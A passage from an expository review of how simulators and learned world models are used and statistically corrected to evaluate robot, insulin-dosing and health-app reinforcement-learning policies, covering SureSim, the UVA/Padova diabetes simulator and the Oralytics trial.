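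*DreamTrue* (2026) measures such invented successes. With an ordinary video model, the line relating predicted success (y) to true success (x) was y = 0.919x + 0.087, so a policy that never succeeded would appear to succeed about 9% of the time. In a safety test, overestimating success is worse than underestimating it, because failures are counted as successes. Further training reduced the average error from 12.9 points to 7.1.

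Other models underrate policies instead. *PrimeSim* (2026) reports that a publicly available video model, despite a correlation of 0.91, underrated the three best of eight policies by 12.0, 12.7 and 18.3 points. PrimeSim's own model ranked all eight correctly, with an average error of 2.8 points and a largest error of 7.0. If the error were that small on real robots, the model would be accurate enough for many decisions about robot arms, but not for checking a harm rate of 1%. However, both of these studies used a conventional simulator in place of real robots, so the errors don't include differences between that simulator and a real robot.

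*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports the strongest agreement with real robot results. Six policies each ran in the same 90 real sessions, and predicted and real success had a correlation of 0.983 and an MMRV of 0.002. The video model received the first image and the policy's whole sequence of actions, then generated the rest of the session. Because the policy never had to react to a generated image, the test was closer to replaying a session than to running the policy in simulation.

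### Correcting a simulator with paired trials

Real trials can be used to correct simulated results as well as to grade the simulator. In a paired trial, a team runs the same case in reality and in the simulator, and the difference between the two results is the simulator's error for that case. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) presents SureSim, a method that uses a small number of paired trials to correct a large number of simulated ones. SureSim applies a general statistical technique called prediction-powered inference, which astronomers can also use to classify galaxies. A computer labels a huge number of images, people label a few of the same images, and astronomers use the disagreements to correct the total.

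Let Y be the real result of one case, from 0 for failure to 1 for success, and f the simulated result of the same case. The quantity of interest is the average of Y over all the cases the policy might meet. Adding and subtracting f gives

E[Y] = E[f] + E[Y − f]

The average of f needs only simulations, which are cheap. The average of Y − f is the simulator's average error, and only paired trials can measure it. With N extra simulations and n pairs, the estimate is

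(average of f over the N extra simulations) + (average of Y − f over the n pairs)

Suppose a team tests a policy on 50 cases both in reality and in simulation, and it averages 0.80 in reality and 0.90 in simulation. In 1,000 further simulations, it averages 0.88. The estimate of real performance is 0.88 + (0.80 − 0.90) = 0.78. This is lower than the real average of 0.80 because the 50 paired cases seem to have been slightly easier than usual, with a simulated average of 0.90 rather than 0.88.

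The simulator can be badly wrong without biasing this estimate, as long as the paired cases and the extra simulated cases are drawn at random from the same population. If every simulated score were 30 points too high, the real scores in the pairs would be 30 points lower than the simulated ones, and subtracting that difference would remove the error.

The robot experiments only approximated that condition. The team had about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and took the extra simulated objects from a separate library of more than 2,100 after removing those with no real counterpart. In one experiment, the policy averaged 0.825 on the real objects, 0.820 on the same objects in simulation, and 0.772 on the library objects. The resulting estimate is about 0.78. Some of the drop of nearly five points from the real average may arise because the library objects were harder, rather than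 from correcting an error.

### When the correction is worth making

The correction can also add noise. If the extra simulations are separate from the pairs, the variance of the estimate is

Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n

With unlimited simulations, the first term disappears. Real trials alone would give a variance of Var(Y)/n, so the simulator helps only if Var(Y − f) is smaller than Var(Y). If real and simulated results have the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ across the paired cases, then

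Var(Y − f) = σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

This is smaller than σ² only if ρ is greater than 0.5. Below that, the team would get a more precise answer by ignoring the simulator.

The correlation ρ in this formula is calculated over individual cases under one policy, whereas SimFoundry's is calculated over the average scores of several policies. A simulator could rank ten policies perfectly and still be unable to predict which objects any of them will drop. Ariq and Ahmad ran into a related problem when they started pairs of policies from identical positions, hoping that the model would make similar errors on both and that a few real trials would then settle which was better. The policies soon moved differently and encountered different model errors. These errors were almost unrelated, with average correlations of 0.007 and 0.090, so the good rankings saved very few real trials.

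A weighted version lowers the bar. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, multiply the simulated results by a number β, so that a poor simulator counts for less:

(average of Y − βf over the pairs) + β × (average of f over the extra simulations)

With β = 1 this is the earlier estimate, and with β = 0 it ignores the simulator. At the best β, and with k extra simulations, the variance is

(Var(Y)/n) × (1 − ρ²k/(k + n))

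With unlimited simulations, the factor on the right becomes 1 − ρ², which is below 1 whenever there is any correlation. The table shows how many paired trials would be as precise as 100 real trials without a simulator, assuming equal variances and unlimited simulations.

| Correlation across cases (ρ) | Paired trials needed, unweighted | Paired trials needed, best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 100 |
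| 0.3 | 140 | 91 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 75 |
| 0.7 | 60 | 51 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 19 |

A team has to estimate both the best weight and the remaining variance from the same few pairs. Badithela and colleagues found in tests that intervals from the weighted method could contain the true value less often than their stated confidence level, and that adding simulations could make this worse. Their unweighted method gives intervals that remain valid however few trials there are, which is probably worth some loss of precision for a safety claim.

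### What SureSim saved

Badithela's team tested SureSim on a robot arm that picked up objects and put them on a plate or in a box. Partial success counted, so an arm that grasped an object but failed to release it properly scored 0.75. Each analysis used 60 pairs.

| Policy and setting | Correlation across pairs | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained only to move a tomato, tried on many objects | 0.72 | Over 25% |
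| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| π0, the three easier starting positions | about −0.05 | None |

For the tomato policy, 700 extra simulations reduced the width of the 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16. This reduces the number of real trials needed by a quarter, which is worthwhile in a robotics laboratory, but simulation is still far from replacing them. The reduction required a carefully matched simulator, with a scanned background and a model of each real object.

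More simulation would not have helped much. Only the 60 pairs measure the simulator's error, so the uncertainty can't fall below √(Var(Y − f)/n). For the tomato policy, Var(Y − f) was 0.054, which makes this floor 0.030, compared with 0.042 for 60 real trials alone. In a separate check with up to 50,000 simulated results, which reused objects, SureSim's interval had essentially stopped shrinking by 5,000. Lowering the floor requires either more pairs (240 to halve it) or a simulator that predicts individual cases better.

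The setting with no savings is the most instructive for safety. On the three easier starting positions, π0 almost always did well, with a real average of 0.983, so the simulator had little variation to predict. The small simulated differences between objects were unrelated to the real ones. The variance of the real results was 0.014 and the variance of Y − f was 0.029, so the correction added more noise than the real results contained. A medical system nearly ready for patients should look much like this, with good results in almost every case and rare failures that matter a great deal.

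### Why the correction fails at first contact

Each pair must include the real result of the algorithm's own action. No such results exist for people before the algorithm is first tried on them, so the correction has no cases to average and half of the estimate is missing.

A team could borrow pairs of simulated and real results from another setting, such as tests of an exoskeleton on a dummy, records from an older controller, or trials with healthy volunteers before patients. A correction based on these pairs is right only if the simulator is off by the same amount in the new setting, which the team has to assume. The weighted method can also use results from an earlier version of a system in place of simulated results, but it still needs some real trials of the current version to pair them with.

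Pairs are also harder to make with people than with objects. Badithela's team could build a model of a toy from a single photograph. To match a particular patient, a propofol simulator would need to include how strongly that patient responds to propofol, which doctors usually find out by giving the drug. For the tomato policy, the robot team also averaged five real attempts per object, which reduced the effect of luck and so raised the correlation, but a patient can't have the same first dose five times.

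Once a trial has begun, the method could help estimate common, measurable outcomes, such as how long patients stay within a target range of sedation. It would help much less with rare harms. Suppose a controller harms 1% of real patients but only 0.1% of simulated ones. In 50 pairs of real and simulated patients, there is nearly a 60% chance that no one in either group is harmed. The correction is then zero, and the estimate stays at the simulator's 0.1%, a tenth of the true rate. A valid confidence interval would extend well above 0.1%, but its width would depend on the 50 real patients, and the thousands of simulated ones would add almost no information.

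A simulator would also have to be very good at predicting rare harms for the unweighted correction to help. Suppose harm occurs in 1% of real cases and 1% of simulated ones, and the simulator correctly identifies half of the patients who will be harmed. The correlation between simulated and real outcomes is then 0.495, just below the level at which the correction starts to help. Luo, Yang and colleagues say that their method is only one part of validation, and that extreme outcomes and known ways of failing need separate tests.

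An algorithm that keeps learning adds another difficulty, because each pair measures the simulator's error for only one version of the policy. The propofol controller updates itself after every 20 patients, so each version can supply at most 20 pairs. The team could pool pairs from many versions, but only if the simulator is equally wrong about all of them. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar versions of a policy may misrank a version that reaches new situations or exploits a flaw in the model.

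Further training can quickly change a policy's real performance without warning. Ariq and Ahmad gave ten policies for each of two tasks 500 more training steps inside the learned model. The policies' true scores fell by an average of 22 points for running and 28 for walking, where the best policies had scored about 116 and 171, respectively. Pairs of simulated and true scores collected before those 500 steps would no longer have described the policies.

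## The diabetes simulator that replaced animal tests

In January 2008 the FDA accepted a computer simulator of type 1 diabetes in place of animal trials for testing algorithms that control insulin. That April it permitted a human trial of one such algorithm based solely on simulated results. The developers had no paired trials to use in correcting the simulator, because nobody had yet received a dose from the algorithm. Kovatchev (2012), in *Diabetes Technology*, calls the FDA's acceptance unprecedented. Kovatchev helped make the simulator, but the description seems fair.

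### The loop and the model of the body

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lets the body take glucose out of the blood, so they have to dose themselves with it. Too little insulin leaves their glucose high, which damages the eyes, kidneys and blood vessels over years. Too much makes it fall too low, which can quickly cause confusion, seizures, coma or death. Doctors usually aim for 70 to 180 milligrams of glucose per decilitre of blood (mg/dl).

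An artificial pancreas automates insulin dosing. A sensor under the skin reports glucose every 5 to 10 minutes, a controller calculates a dose, and a pump infuses the insulin under the skin. The sensor measures glucose in the fluid between cells, which usually lags behind blood glucose by 4 to 10 minutes. The insulin also takes time to reach the bloodstream, and, as with propofol, the controller can't remove a dose once it has been given.

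Most controllers are one of two types. A proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller reacts to how far glucose is from its target, how long it has been off target and how fast it is changing. Model-predictive control (MPC) uses a model of the patient to forecast glucose under different doses and picks the dose with the best forecast.

The simulator came from the universities of Virginia and Padova, and people usually call it UVA/Padova. At its centre are equations that track where glucose goes. Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014), in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*, give them as

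dGp/dt = EGP + Ra − Uii − E − k₁Gp + k₂Gt

dGt/dt = −Uid + k₁Gp − k₂Gt

Gp is the amount of glucose in the blood and in tissues that exchange glucose with it quickly, and Gt is the amount in slower tissues such as muscle. The liver adds glucose at the rate EGP, and the gut adds it at the rate Ra after a meal. The brain and red blood cells use it at a constant rate, Uii, and the kidneys remove some (E) when the level is very high. The terms with k₁ and k₂ move glucose between the two compartments. Insulin lowers EGP and raises Uid, the rate at which the slower tissues use glucose. In the 2008 version,

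Uid = (Vm₀ + Vmx·X) × Gt / (Km₀ + Gt)

where X is the delayed action of insulin and the other symbols are constants that differ between people. Further equations cover digestion and the movement of insulin from the skin to the blood.

The model has 26 adjustable parameters, and each set of values defines one virtual patient. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) describes a virtual cohort of 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. The adults needed between 21 and 98 units of insulin a day, and the effect of insulin on their glucose use varied more than sevenfold.

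Kovatchev's team also modelled three brands of glucose sensor and two pumps. A sensor's successive errors are correlated, because a badly calibrated sensor stays wrong for hours. The team modelled this correlation along with the sensor's lag and calibration error, then compared the simulated readings with data from 56 real sensors worn by 28 patients. Errors exceeded 30 mg/dl in 2.3% of the real readings and 2.8% of the simulated ones.

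### Why the acceptance was reasonable

The model was well grounded in measurements. According to Visentin, whose doctoral thesis at Padova dealt with the simulator, its makers fitted it to data from 204 people, including glucose levels and estimates of how fast glucose entered and left the blood. Several combinations of digestion, liver output and insulin action can produce the same glucose curve, so fitting the model to the curve alone might give the wrong combination. The makers also checked that the virtual patients reproduced glucose traces from two sets of clinical studies and the amount by which a unit of insulin lowers glucose in real children and adults. None of these checks involved the new controller.

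Animal testing, the alternative to the simulator, was also weak. *The FDA Accepted Uva/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Cobelli, 2022) describes the earlier route as animal studies followed by human studies. Kovatchev and colleagues argued that a large simulated cohort would cover the differences between patients better than a small group of animals. This is plausible, but they gave no figures on how well animal results had predicted human ones. The best figures come from heart drugs. *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* (Balmus, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2017 study that tested 62 compounds on 1,213 simulated human heart cells. The simulation predicted which drugs carried a risk of a dangerous heart rhythm with 89% accuracy, compared with 75% for experiments on rabbit hearts. In diabetes, the device company Medtronic kept using animal tests alongside its own simulator,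 according to the 2011 review *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes*.

A simulator also allows tests that would be unethical in people. Kovatchev's team simulated a pump that jammed at full speed and emptied its 300-unit reservoir. Glucose fell from 110 to 70 mg/dl in 37.5 minutes in a virtual patient who was very sensitive to insulin, while the same drop took more than two hours in a very resistant one. Figures like these help designers decide how quickly an alarm has to sound. The review lists other faults that developers can simulate, including lost sensor data, large calibration errors and meals the patient forgets to announce.

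The best reason for the FDA to accept the simulator was probably that its makers claimed so little for it. They wrote that good simulated performance does not guarantee good performance in people, and that simulation is "only a prerequisite to, but not a substitute for, clinical trials". They meant it for testing extreme situations and ruling out bad controllers. In one demonstration, a PID controller gave a virtual patient too much insulin and caused low glucose a few hours after meals, a fault also seen in an earlier human trial. The makers added that a better-tuned PID controller might have done well. If the simulator wrongly rejects a controller, the developers lose some work but no patient gets hurt, whereas a bad controller that passes has to be caught in the next test.

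That next test was a small study in a clinic, where staff could measure glucose and treat low blood sugar. Researchers had already been testing closed-loop insulin delivery on people in hospitals since the 1970s, sending insulin directly into a vein and, in one case, using a machine the size of a refrigerator.

### The first human results

The trials began in April 2008 at Virginia, Padova and Montpellier in France. *Multinational study of subcutaneous model-predictive closed-loop control in type 1 diabetes mellitus* (Cobelli, Maran and colleagues, 2010) reports the results for 20 adults. The study compared an MPC controller with the best standard pump treatment, under identical conditions in the clinic. The controller reduced night-time episodes of glucose below 70 mg/dl from 23 to 5 and raised the share of the night spent between 70 and 140 mg/dl from 64% to 78%.

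The human study is good evidence that a controller designed entirely on virtual patients can work in real ones, but weaker evidence that the simulator was accurate. Dalla Man and Cobelli (2007), in *Model Predictive Control of Type 1 Diabetes*, found that MPC generally kept glucose steadier than PID in a simulated trial. The human study didn't test that ranking because it compared MPC with standard treatment. MPC could also beat standard treatment even if the simulated glucose levels were quite inaccurate.

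Cobelli's team concluded that simulation is a viable alternative to animal trials for preclinical testing. But we can't tell from one successful controller how often controllers that pass in simulation fail in people. The outcome was also mild, because glucose of 69 mg/dl counts as a low but rarely harms anyone. Twenty people are far too few to estimate the rate of seizures.

The researchers removed supervision slowly. In two other early trials, staff copied every sensor reading into the controller and entered every pump command by hand, so they could have stopped an unusual dose. The first tests of a wearable version outside hospital took place in October 2011, three and a half years after the first trials. They lasted two days and used a smartphone system designed for remote monitoring. A 38-patient trial published in 2012 used a fully automatic loop, but the patients stayed in the clinic,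 connected to a laptop. Balmus and colleagues report that six algorithms developed with the simulator have since reached clinical practice, and that two have clearance in both the United States and Europe.

### What the simulator got wrong

Kovatchev and colleagues said the virtual patients were based on real people's data and covered the variation seen in type 1 diabetes. But Dalla Man and colleagues later reported that in 2008 the only reliable data on how the parameters vary together came from adults without diabetes. The simulator's developers shifted some of the averages, for example by raising the liver's glucose output, and assumed that people with diabetes differ from one another just as much as healthy people do. They created the virtual adolescents and children by shifting the averages again. If diabetes itself makes people more varied, the cohort would have had too few extreme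 patients, and drawing more virtual patients from the same distribution wouldn't have corrected that.

Drawing parameters at random could also produce patients who made no physiological sense, so the 2013 version discards some of them. For instance, a virtual patient's glucose must settle above 300 mg/dl without insulin. Another rule removes patients whose combination of parameters is beyond the 95th percentile in distance from the average. This makes the cohort more believable, but a safety test may need some of those unusual patients.

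The 2008 version was also poor at low glucose, which is the most urgent danger of an insulin controller. When glucose falls below a certain level, insulin's effect on glucose use becomes stronger, and the original equation left this out. The 2013 version changes it to

Uid = (Vm₀ + Vmx·X·(1 + r₁·risk)) × Gt / (Km₀ + Gt)

where r₁ is a constant that varies between patients. The risk term is zero at or above the patient's usual glucose level, grows as glucose falls, and stops growing below 60 mg/dl. The old version would have underestimated how strongly insulin pulls glucose down in this range. It also left out glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose when it gets low, so it had a second error in the opposite direction. These errors might cancel out in one patient and add up to a serious mistake in another, especially as the glucagon response tends to weaken over years of diabetes.

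Dalla Man's team checked the stronger insulin effect against data from 32 patients whose glucose researchers had lowered to 50 mg/dl. The team fitted a simplified model to the readings above 60 and used it to predict the rest. The predictions were too low, as the team had expected, because this model didn't include the body's defences against low glucose. The test was therefore lenient, since a model that exaggerated the effect of insulin would have erred in the same direction.

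In the 2008 and 2013 versions, a virtual patient's parameters also stayed fixed all day, so the patient responded to a meal the same way at any hour. Real people's response to insulin changes during the day, and many people's glucose rises towards morning. A controller tuned on the simulator could therefore give the right dose at dinner and the wrong one at breakfast. The simulator's makers knew about this gap in 2009 and said they lacked the measurements to fill it. Dalla Man and colleagues state that the FDA had accepted both versions only for simulating a single meal, and that simulations of several meals would not be realistic.

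The 2017 version added these daily rhythms. Visentin and Schiavon report in *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal to Single Day* that it reproduces the within-day variation seen in clinical data, including the rise at night. In *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) list its remaining weaknesses as rigid modelling of exercise and limited handling of fat and protein. Older versions stay in use after a better one appears. *Towards the Integration of an Islet-Based Biosensor in Closed-Loop Therapies* used the commercial version 3.2, which assumes no daily rhythm, and acknowledges that this limits what its multi-meal simulations can show.

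Another approach is replay simulation, in which researchers fit the model to one person's recorded glucose, insulin and meals, then estimate what would have happened with different doses. Villa-Tamayo, Colmegna and Breton tested this method in *Validation of the UVA Simulation Replay Methodology Using Clinical Data* by trying to reproduce a randomised trial. They say ordinary simulators often include too little variety in behaviour. Replay includes the late meals and missed doses that people actually had, but it has to assume that they would have eaten and behaved the same way under the new treatment.

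### Controllers that learn

Engineers wrote the decision rules of the first controllers and used the simulator to tune and test them. Some later versions learned a little, as in run-to-run control, where the program adjusts its settings from day to day, for example to suit a person's usual mealtimes. Eighteen adults who had already used a non-adaptive artificial pancreas for a month then tried an adaptive one of this kind in their daily lives.

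Reinforcement learning depends much more heavily on the simulator, because the policy is learned by practising on virtual patients. The simulator's errors can affect both the policy and its test, and training may produce a policy that scores well because of those errors. Its appeal is that a learned policy might handle meals without the patient counting and announcing carbohydrates.

The designers still have to say what counts as good control. Many use a risk score that Kovatchev and colleagues developed:

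risk(g) = 10 × [1.509 × ((ln g)^1.084 − 5.381)]²

where g is glucose in mg/dl. The score is zero at about 112.5 and rises on both sides. It gives nearly the same value, about 7.7, to 70 and 180, and about 22.5 to both 50 and 250. A policy rewarded for keeping the average score down would therefore accept an extra hour at 50 to avoid slightly more than an hour at 250. Many doctors wouldn't, since the first can make a person pass out while the second mostly does damage if it continues for a long time. Designers often add a large penalty for very low glucose for this reason.

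*A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system intended to make such a policy safer. The system learns to predict glucose from data the policy generates during training. It then simulates several possible doses and rejects any that it predicts will take glucose below 54 mg/dl. If it rejects them all, a simple safety controller takes over. Virtual adults spent 72.51% of the time between 70 and 180 mg/dl, 2.54 percentage points more than with the system this one was built on, with no increase in severe highs or lows.

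The safety limiter is a sensible idea, but this test can't show how well it would protect a person, because the predictor learned from the same simulated patients as the policy. If those patients respond less to insulin at low glucose than real people do, the policy will give too much insulin, the predictor will approve it, and the error won't show up until the system treats a real patient.

Other work has the same limit. Viroonluecha, Egea-Lopez and Santa (2022), in *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients*, found that straightforward uses of reinforcement learning did not work properly, then beat a PID controller in simulation by having the program observe and act less often. Huang and colleagues describe earlier work by Fox and colleagues, in which a learned policy reduced the total time with low glucose by 99.8%. The data covered more than 2.1 million simulated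 hours, or about eight years for each of 30 virtual patients, all generated from one set of equations.

Many of these studies use Simglucose, a free Python copy of the simulator. *Shortcomings in the Evaluation of Blood Glucose Forecasting* explains that the original requires algorithms to run inside a block of Matlab Simulink, a commercial program. Simglucose reproduces the 2008 version, so it lacks the daily rhythms and the improved equations for low glucose. Papers often call Simglucose FDA-approved, but the FDA accepted the universities' own software, and only for certain preclinical tests. Kovatchev and colleagues themselves warned in 2009 against claiming that the universities' software had FDA approval.

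Some learning systems have been tested in people. In 2024 Kovatchev's group reported a trial of a neural network it had trained to imitate an existing model predictive controller. Fifteen adults used both systems during supervised hotel stays, and their glucose was in range 86% of the time with the network and 87% with the original. Imitation makes a first trial easier to justify, because engineers can compare the network's doses with those of a controller that people have already used. They have no such reference for a policy that learned its own strategy in a simulator.

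Reinforcement learning has also guided insulin doses for people with type 2 diabetes, who usually still make some insulin. Guangyu Wang and colleagues reported in 2023 that average glucose fell from about 200 to 155 mg/dl in 16 hospital patients. The trial had no comparison group, so ordinary hospital care could explain some of the fall. The system advised on doses over days of treatment, a much slower task than running a pump every few minutes.

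A larger trial used simulation to adjust a controller that people were already wearing. Balmus and colleagues describe a randomised study in which Kovatchev's group regularly optimised the pump settings of 72 people with type 1 diabetes by replaying each person's own data. Those who could experiment with their simulated counterpart spent more time in the target glucose range. Each new setting was a change to a treatment the person had already tolerated, so the simulator had to predict only the effect of that change.

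### Judging a simulator by its use

Regulators now have a more formal way to make the judgement that the FDA made in 2008. In 2018 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published the standard V&V 40 (for verification and validation). As Balmus and colleagues explain, developers use it to assess a model's credibility for a stated context of use, meaning the specific question that the model will help to answer. They then work out the model risk, which depends on the model's influence (how much the decision rests on it compared with other evidence) and the consequence of a wrong decision. Models with higher risk need more checking.

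The diabetes simulator can therefore be good enough for one purpose but not another. The table applies the standard's approach to four possible uses.

| Use of the simulator | Influence on the decision | Consequence if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping weak controllers early | High | Developers may lose a good design |
| Permitting a short trial in a clinic | High if it replaces animal tests | Low glucose, with staff there to treat it |
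| Supporting home use after clinic trials | Lower, because human results exist | Severe low glucose, possibly during sleep |
| Permitting home use with no earlier trial | High | Severe low glucose, possibly during sleep |

The 2008 decision belongs in the second row because the simulator had great influence, but the clinical setting limited the harm an error could do. A decision in the fourth row would require far stronger evidence, and the 2008 simulator would probably not have qualified because it performed poorly at low glucose.

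The FDA extended this approach in its 2023 guidance on simulation for medical devices. The guidance sets out eight categories of evidence, from checks that the code works as intended to comparisons with tests in living subjects. One category, population-based validation, compares the results of a whole virtual cohort with clinical data, without matching individual patients. This suits a simulator like UVA/Padova, whose virtual patients don't correspond to particular people. But a cohort can match the average and spread of real results and still be wrong about the few patients most likely to be harmed. The guidance also doesn't give specific advice on how to build a virtual cohort.

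The newest document for drugs is M15, a guideline that the International Council for Harmonisation adopted in January 2026. It uses the same ideas and adds *model impact*, which measures how far the proposed use departs from what regulators normally expect. Replacing a clinical trial with virtual patients would count as high impact. Under M15, higher-risk uses may need validation against independent data, meaning data not used to build the model.

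Published studies often fall short of M15. Balmus and colleagues chose the simulated trial that best matched it for each of five organ systems, and only the heart study defined its context of use. The diabetes study used UVA/Padova to test faster-acting insulins. Its simulated insulin levels matched experimental data, but the model had been calibrated on the same data, and the study had no independent check. The FDA's 2008 acceptance of the simulator doesn't provide that check, because it covered a different question. The developer of a reinforcement learning controller would have the same problem, and would also need evidence that the simulator is accurate for the unusual doses the controller may try.

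## Testing an algorithm that keeps learning during the trial

The diabetes simulator is based on equations for how the body handles glucose. No such equations exist for whether someone will brush their teeth, so developers of health apps have to build their simulators from data on how earlier users behaved. Oralytics, a study that sends people messages about brushing, is one of the best-documented cases of an algorithm that went from such a simulator into a trial and kept learning from the participants.

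The team had one chance to get the design right. Trella and colleagues call design decisions like these a "one-way door". The US National Institutes of Health, which funded the trial, requires researchers to register a trial's treatment in advance. If they change it midway, other scientists can't tell exactly what the trial tested. The team therefore fixed the learning rule beforehand and let only the resulting policy change.

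### How Oralytics decides

*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the version that ran in the trial, which differs somewhat from the 2022 design. The trial version uses Thompson sampling, which picks each action with roughly the probability that it is the best one, given the data so far, so it still sometimes tries an action that looks slightly worse if the estimate of its effect is uncertain.

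The algorithm needs a model of the reward, and the important part of that model is what a prompt adds:

extra seconds = β₀ + β₁ × evening + β₂ × recent brushing + β₃ × recent prompts + β₄ × opened app yesterday

The algorithm learns each β from data and keeps a bell curve of plausible values for it. Before the trial, the team centred four of the five curves on zero, assuming that prompts were as likely to hurt as to help. They centred the curve for β₄ on 53 seconds, with a standard deviation of 56 seconds, because they expected a prompt to add that much more time for someone who had opened the app the day before than for someone who had not.

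Every Sunday morning, the algorithm updates these curves using all the data from all the participants so far. The new estimate is a compromise between the old one and the data, and whichever is more precise counts for more. For a single β with old mean m and variance v, and data showing an average difference d with variance u, the update is

new mean = (m/v + d/u) / (1/v + 1/u)

new variance = 1 / (1/v + 1/u)

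On mornings when people hadn't opened the app the day before and had middling values for recent brushing and prompts, the estimated effect of a prompt depends only on β₀. The estimate of β₀ starts at 0 with a standard deviation of 17 seconds. The algorithm assumed that single brushing sessions vary around its predictions with a standard deviation of about 62 seconds. If people brush for an average of 10 seconds longer on 100 such mornings with a prompt than on 100 without, the estimate moves to 7.9 seconds and its standard deviation falls to 7.8.

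The last step turns the estimate into a probability of sending a prompt. Ordinary Thompson sampling draws one value at random from the curve and sends a prompt if the value is above zero. In this example, it would have sent a prompt on 50% of such mornings before the update and 84% afterwards. Oralytics replaces the cut-off at zero with a smooth S-shaped curve, so that a repeat of the trial would produce more similar probabilities. It also keeps the probability away from 0 and 1. The 2022 design set the limits at 35% and 75%, so even a prompt that looked very effective would have gone out only three times in four. If the algorithm is right, the limits lead to somewhat less brushing, but they ensure that the trial keeps producing comparisons researchers can analyse later.

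The algorithm considers only the next brushing session. With 140 decisions per person and very noisy data, the team judged that the algorithm could not reliably learn how a prompt today affects brushing next week. But people get tired of prompts, so the designers subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever the algorithm prompted someone who had recently received many. They subtracted a second penalty when it prompted someone who was already brushing well and had received a fair number.

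### A testbed with no prompts in its data

The design team compared candidate algorithms in a testbed, a group of simulators that differ in ways the designers worried about. They built it using data from an earlier study, ROBAS 2, which had recorded 32 people's brushing for 28 days. In about 40% of the sessions, the person didn't brush.

The team started with a base simulator that imitated these records as closely as possible. One model for everybody produced too little variation, both between people and from one day to the next, so the team fitted a separate model to each person. In simplified form,

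brushing time = Z × Y

where Z is 1 if the person brushes and 0 if not, and Y is how long they brush. Both depended on the time of day, the weekend, the previous day's brushing and how regularly the person had brushed that week. The random variation in Z and Y supplied the noise.

The team then made four variants of the base simulator, one for each combination of two settings. People's habits either stayed the same or drifted during the study, and prompts either had the same effect on everyone or affected some people more than others. The drift was partly a guess, since ROBAS 2 lasted 28 days and Oralytics would last 70. The team stretched the ROBAS 2 trend over the longer period, so people changed as much in ten simulated weeks as they had in four real ones.

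The effect of a prompt was much more of a guess, since the records included no prompts. With advice from experts, the team decided that a prompt should matter no more than things like the time of day. They set the size of a prompt's effect to the average size of those influences in the 32 people, and used the same influences to set how much the effect varied between people. The testbed's response to prompts therefore reflects how much people's brushing differs between, say, mornings and evenings.

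Trella's team ran 100 simulated trials of 72 people for each of six candidate algorithms in each world. Three candidates used a simple linear model of the reward, and three used a more realistic model that allowed for the many sessions with no brushing. Each model had three versions, which learned from each person separately, from groups of four, or from everyone together. The linear model that pooled everyone's data did best in all four worlds, averaging 101 to 111 seconds of brushing per session, compared with 97 to 106 when it learned from each person separately. The more realistic model had more parameters to estimate and too little data to estimate them.

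This is useful evidence about pooling, because whether pooling helps depends largely on how noisy brushing is and how few sessions each person contributes, and the team had measured both. The evidence is weaker if people differ much more in how they respond to prompts than the experts assumed. The testbed provides no evidence that prompts work, because its designers built that assumption into it.

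The developers knew about much of this. They said they might not have considered a wide enough range of variants, and planned to add more varied users. They also noticed that when they used ROBAS 2 both to build the simulator and to set the algorithm's starting estimates, the algorithm could do well with almost no learning. With records from only 32 people, it is hard to avoid using the same data for both.

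### What went wrong in the trial

*Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a pilot with 10 people in spring 2023. The main trial, which the university's ethics board had approved, ran from September 2023 to July 2024 and gradually enrolled 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles. An engineering fault made seven patients' data unusable, leaving 72 for the analysis of the algorithm.

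The service that ran the algorithm also went down twice, for two days each time. The November 2023 outage affected 23 people and the January 2024 one affected 24. The team had planned for this with fallback methods, which are procedures written in advance that take over when something fails:

- Every morning, the system made a schedule of prompts for the rest of each person's 70 days. If a phone couldn't get a new schedule, it kept using the last one.
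- If the system couldn't make a schedule, it sent each prompt with a probability of 50%.
- If data arrived damaged or late, the system stored them but left them out of the weekly update.

All three ran during the trial. The stored schedules helped the most people because they covered both outages, but they became less personal the longer they ran. They used current information on the first day and guesses about recent brushing and app use for the next two weeks. After that, each decision was random, with even odds.

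The fallbacks missed some failures. Early in the trial, staff noticed on a dashboard that very few participants had prompts scheduled. The algorithm was working, but the program that collected its schedules hadn't waited long enough and had sent some people blank ones. Engineers fixed this on the next working day. Later, as more people joined, the system exceeded its limit on requests for app data and got empty replies.

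None of these failures involved brushing behaviour, so even a perfect simulator of brushing could not have revealed them. The testbed had no servers, phones or request limits. To find such faults in advance, a team has to test the whole system, including what happens when parts of it stop responding.

A coin toss is also an unusually easy fallback to accept. A controller for insulin or propofol would need a fallback safe enough to treat patients on its own.

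### Prompts that came too late

One problem in the trial did come from behaviour, and the engineers' alarms could not detect it. Participants gave their usual brushing times at the start, and the system timed prompts by those answers for all 70 days. Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors*, checked these times against the toothbrush records of 69 participants. They left out ten people whose messages arrived outside the 70 days because of device synchronisation problems.

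Each day had two 12-hour windows, morning and evening. In 1,808 windows, a person both received a prompt and brushed. In 47.6% of these, the person brushed before the prompt arrived. When the prompt came first, the person brushed an average of 2.2 hours later. Some people kept to the brushing times they had given, some drifted away from them, and others had never brushed at those times.

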